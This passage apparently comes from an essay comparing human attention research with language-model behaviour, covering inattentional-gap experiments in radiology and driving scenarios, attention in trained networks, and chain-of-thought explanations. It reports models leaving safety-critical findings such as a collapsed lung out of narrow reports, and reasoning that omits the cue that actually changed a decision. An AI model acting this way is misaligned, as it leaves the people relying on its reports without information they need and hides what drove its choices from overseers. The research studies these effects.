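Shin calls the difference the inattentional gap. For each model $m$ and scenario $i$, it is

$$IG_{m,i}=R^{\text{open}}_{m,i}-R^{\text{task}}_{m,i}$$

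where $R$ is 1 if the response reports the finding and 0 if it doesn't. Only scenarios with $R^{\text{open}}=1$ count, so a finding that the model can't recognize at all doesn't add to the gap.

The lowest figures are probably somewhat too low, because the two language models used as judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each response, and a work-up might mention the second finding after that. When Shin reran the work-up instruction with the judges reading whole responses, the two OpenAI models reported the finding 19% to 20% of the time. The scenarios are also less varied than one would expect from their number, since they reuse the same 16 descriptions. Neither problem comes close to explaining the gap for the OpenAI models.

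The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios, where the second item was an obvious hazard such as a child entering the road. When asked only for the status of the vehicle ahead, the models still reported the hazard 58% to 97% of the time. In another test, Shin pasted a star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the models to count ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but mentioned it in 96% of cases when asked to describe everything. The 12 images included two duplicates and two that weren't X-rays, though the result holds without them.

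More capable models don't necessarily do better. On 24 of the radiology scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the second finding at most 9% of the time under either narrow instruction. GPT-5 never reported it, but it often used up its token allowance on reasoning and returned nothing, which left only nine usable pairs for the work-up instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the finding in 83% to 96% of cases, including 96% when it was told not to mention any other finding or safety warning and that doing so would count as a failure.

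Shin's best explanation is the breadth of the answer a model sets out to write. Adding a single question about the nodule to a general request for a report cut the average response from 1,770 characters to 189, and the responses almost never mentioned the second finding. With three questions, the responses grew longer again, and Claude Haiku mentioned the finding 88% of the time. The OpenAI models still never mentioned it, so length can't be the full explanation.

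Shin responds to the objection that the models only followed instructions by pointing out that the people in these experiments did too. Observers miss the gorilla because they are told to count passes, and 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning when asked whether the patient had melanoma. On this view, a task determines what counts as relevant through its instructions, for both people and models.

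The reply is convincing for the work-up instruction, which doesn't forbid mentioning other findings. Opus 4.8 shows that a model can complete the work-up and still mention a collapsed lung. The reply is much less convincing for the instruction to report nothing else, because a mention rate of zero may only mean that the model followed the instruction.

It also doesn't establish that the models were blind to anything. When asked, people who miss the gorilla generally say they didn't see it. Shin used the open instruction in a separate run, which shows that the model could report the finding but doesn't show that it had failed to register the finding while writing about the nodule. Asking the model afterwards wouldn't settle this, because it could reread the prompt, as in Mehta's experiment.

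The models therefore left the second finding out of their reports but may well have processed it, and Shin agrees that the effect is in reporting, not perception. Shin also cites a human study by Wood and Simons in which items that people hadn't noticed still influenced their responses. One could test for a similar influence in models by checking whether the second finding changes their advice about the nodule, for instance by making the recommended follow-up more urgent. Shin's 24 matching scenarios without a second finding, written for another purpose, would allow this comparison.

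That other purpose was to test a remedy in which a second model read each scenario along with GPT-4o mini's report and looked for omissions. The second model recovered every finding the reports had left out, and raised a false alarm in three of the 24 scenarios that had nothing to find.

The supplier's boast raised the question of whether the task limits what *influences* a model, and the evidence on this is less reassuring. In Duzan and Cooper Stickland's tests, telling models to stick to practical factors seems to have changed their explanations more than their choices.

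### Training as selection history

If past training biases selection, a network should favor places or features that were useful during training. Some networks do this without any attention mechanism. In *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks*, Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein (2024) trained convolutional networks, an older design for image recognition, to detect a tilted line on the left or right of an image. A box marked one side, and when there was a line, it was inside the box 80% of the time. The trained networks detected lines better inside the box than outside it, much as people do in cueing experiments.

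The best possible strategy for this task shows why no spotlight is necessary. Half of the images contain a line, so the chance of a line is .40 on the marked side and .10 on the other, and the chance of no line is .50. Suppose the image on one side looks twice as likely to come from a line as from no line, and the image on the other side looks half as likely. If the promising side is the marked one, the odds that a line is present are

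$$\frac{.40\times2+.10\times0.5}{.50}=1.7$$

and the best answer is yes. If the promising side is the unmarked one, the odds are

$$\frac{.40\times0.5+.10\times2}{.50}=0.8$$

and the best answer is no. The same faint line gets a different verdict, although the network sees both sides equally well.

In *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks* (2025), the same researchers examined all 1.8 million units in ten such networks. Some units responded more when a line and box appeared on one side and less when they appeared on the other. Nobody had reported this pattern in cueing experiments on animals, but the researchers then found cells with a similar pattern in existing recordings from mice. The networks also had a type of unit that the mice lacked.

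Chapman and Denison (2025), in *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network*, give two reasons why such learning can't account for all of human attention. First, people can act on a new instruction immediately, for example by looking out for a ride-share car after learning its color. Second, people perceive more at a marked location even when a later signal tells them which location to judge, so that the marker no longer helps them guess where the target was. Using the marker would not help a network trained on that task.

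The first reason has since become weaker. Skaza, Shehabi and Eckstein (2026), in *A Task-Optimized Vision–Language Neural Network Produces Human-Like Linguistic Cueing*, added a language component so that the cue could be a phrase such as "focus on the left". The networks' detection rate was 22 percentage points higher after a correct cue than after a misleading one, and the difference in 11 people was 35 points. Words that the networks had never seen in training also shifted their detection. This ability is still much narrower than following arbitrary instructions, but it goes beyond memorizing pairs of cue and target.

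The second reason still holds for these networks. By contrast, *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* describes a network with built-in gating. That network detected fainter patterns at a cued location, even though the cue didn't predict where the pattern would appear. Both designs produce a cueing effect, so we can't identify the mechanism from the effect alone.

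If praise in the training data tended to accompany good companies, a model might treat the supplier's boast as weak evidence of quality, just as the network treats the box as evidence of a line. This is speculative, but it would mean that the model is drawing an inference from the boast rather than being distracted by it, so making the boast less conspicuous might not help much.

Evidence on language models is thinner. Burden and colleagues asked models to find the one shaded sphere lit from the opposite direction to the others. People notice spheres lit from below especially easily, presumably because light usually comes from above. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time when the target was lit from below and 55% when it was lit from above, a bias it could only have learned from training data. Burden and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o to find a 2 among 5s or a 5 among 2s. After 100 examples,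 it was considerably better at this task, even in displays more crowded than any it had trained on, and it also improved at finding a T among Ls.

This compares one model before and after training on the same displays, but what the model learned was still useful in the test. An equivalent of Anderson's experiment would reward a model for relying on a feature, then give it a task where that feature is irrelevant.

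Some biases that seem to come from a model's training history may have other causes. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that models tend to follow the text when it conflicts with the picture it accompanies. It also reports that many answers about images stay the same even when the image is too blurred to see, and that benchmarks reward this. The paper attributes the neglect of images to how models combine the two kinds of input, which depends partly on their design.

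### Explanations that leave out the cause

The closest parallel with people is that models' explanations often left out the cue that had influenced their choice, as the explanations of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did.

But the shoppers explained their choices after making them, while a model writes its chain of thought before its answer. *From generative AI to the brain* (Gros, 2025) describes the model as prompting itself, because it adds its thoughts to the user's input and answers from the combination. The chain of thought can therefore affect the answer, which makes thinking aloud a better human comparison for it. The shoppers' explanations are more like a model's reply when someone later asks it to explain its answer.

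Gros also describes a training method that could make omissions more common. It rewards reasoning that is as informative as possible about the answer while keeping as little as possible of the input's wording. Reasoning trained this way might drop the boast but keep the favorable judgment it led to.

### Differences in mechanism

People have to select because they can't process everything. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, point out that transformers can process every part of the input in parallel. Competition for attention weight limits a token's share within one head, but not how many tokens the model processes. People who find one target often miss the next, whereas in Wick's counting task GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the exact number of Ts in 99% and 97% of displays. Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to explain why a model leaves a dangerous finding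 out of a two-finding scenario.

Zhao and colleagues also describe attention in transformers as driven entirely by data and past learning, without the goals that direct human attention. This is true of the learned matrices, which don't change when the model runs. But the description understates a prompt's effect, since an instruction changes the activations of the text after it, and therefore the queries and keys computed from them.

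Attention weights also do not measure awareness, and they are not even a good measure of where a person would look. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four image-captioning models and compared their weights with the gaze of 49 people who described the same pictures. On a scale where the average agreement between two people is 100%, models that wrote their captions with a transformer reached 47% to 74%, even with the best-matching head. Models with an older recurrent design reached 81% to 89%, even though they spread their attention almost evenly over all 196 regions of the picture, while people concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26.

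Christian and colleagues also compared the weights with brain scans. They expected the best match in the parietal cortex, which helps direct attention, but found the worst match there. The people in the scanner were doing a different task and kept their eyes still, which may partly explain the result.

The human theories also assume an early stage of processing that selects what gets further attention. Nobody has shown that language models have one. Burden and colleagues come closest, using probes on a 90-billion-parameter Llama model. The probes could pick out a target with a unique color in earlier layers than one defined by a combination of features. This shows that simple features become readable sooner, as we would expect in a network that builds complex features from simple ones, but not that anything in the early layers selects what the later layers process.

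Prefill is not a counterpart to pre-attentive selection either, because it uses the whole network and can largely determine the model's conclusion. The phrase "before the visible reasoning" describes only when text appears, not how sophisticated the earlier processing is.

### What the comparison predicts

Experiments with models give good support to two predictions from the human studies. The first is that an agent with a narrow task will often leave important but unrequested information out of its report, though results for Opus 4.8 show that this depends heavily on the model. The second is that an agent's reasoning will often omit a cue that changed its decision, especially one it wouldn't offer as a reason. Because this evidence comes from models, neither prediction requires the mechanisms in humans and models to be alike.

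The other predictions are still hypotheses. It is plausible that a conspicuous boast sways an agent more than a plain one, and that a boast about reputation sways it somewhat less when the request is about delivery terms. An experimenter could test both by showing the boast in plain or conspicuous form with a request about either reputation or delivery terms. If conspicuousness mattered only when the request was about reputation, the task would be limiting its effect, as Folk's theory predicts for people.

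Changing the order of the prompt could then show at which stage the task has its effect. Because of the mask, an instruction can change how the model represents the boast only if it comes before the supplier's page; after the page, it can change only how the model uses that representation. If a request about delivery terms reduced the boast's effect only when it came first, the task would be acting on how the model reads the page. If the order made no difference, the reduction would probably happen later, when the model uses what it has read.
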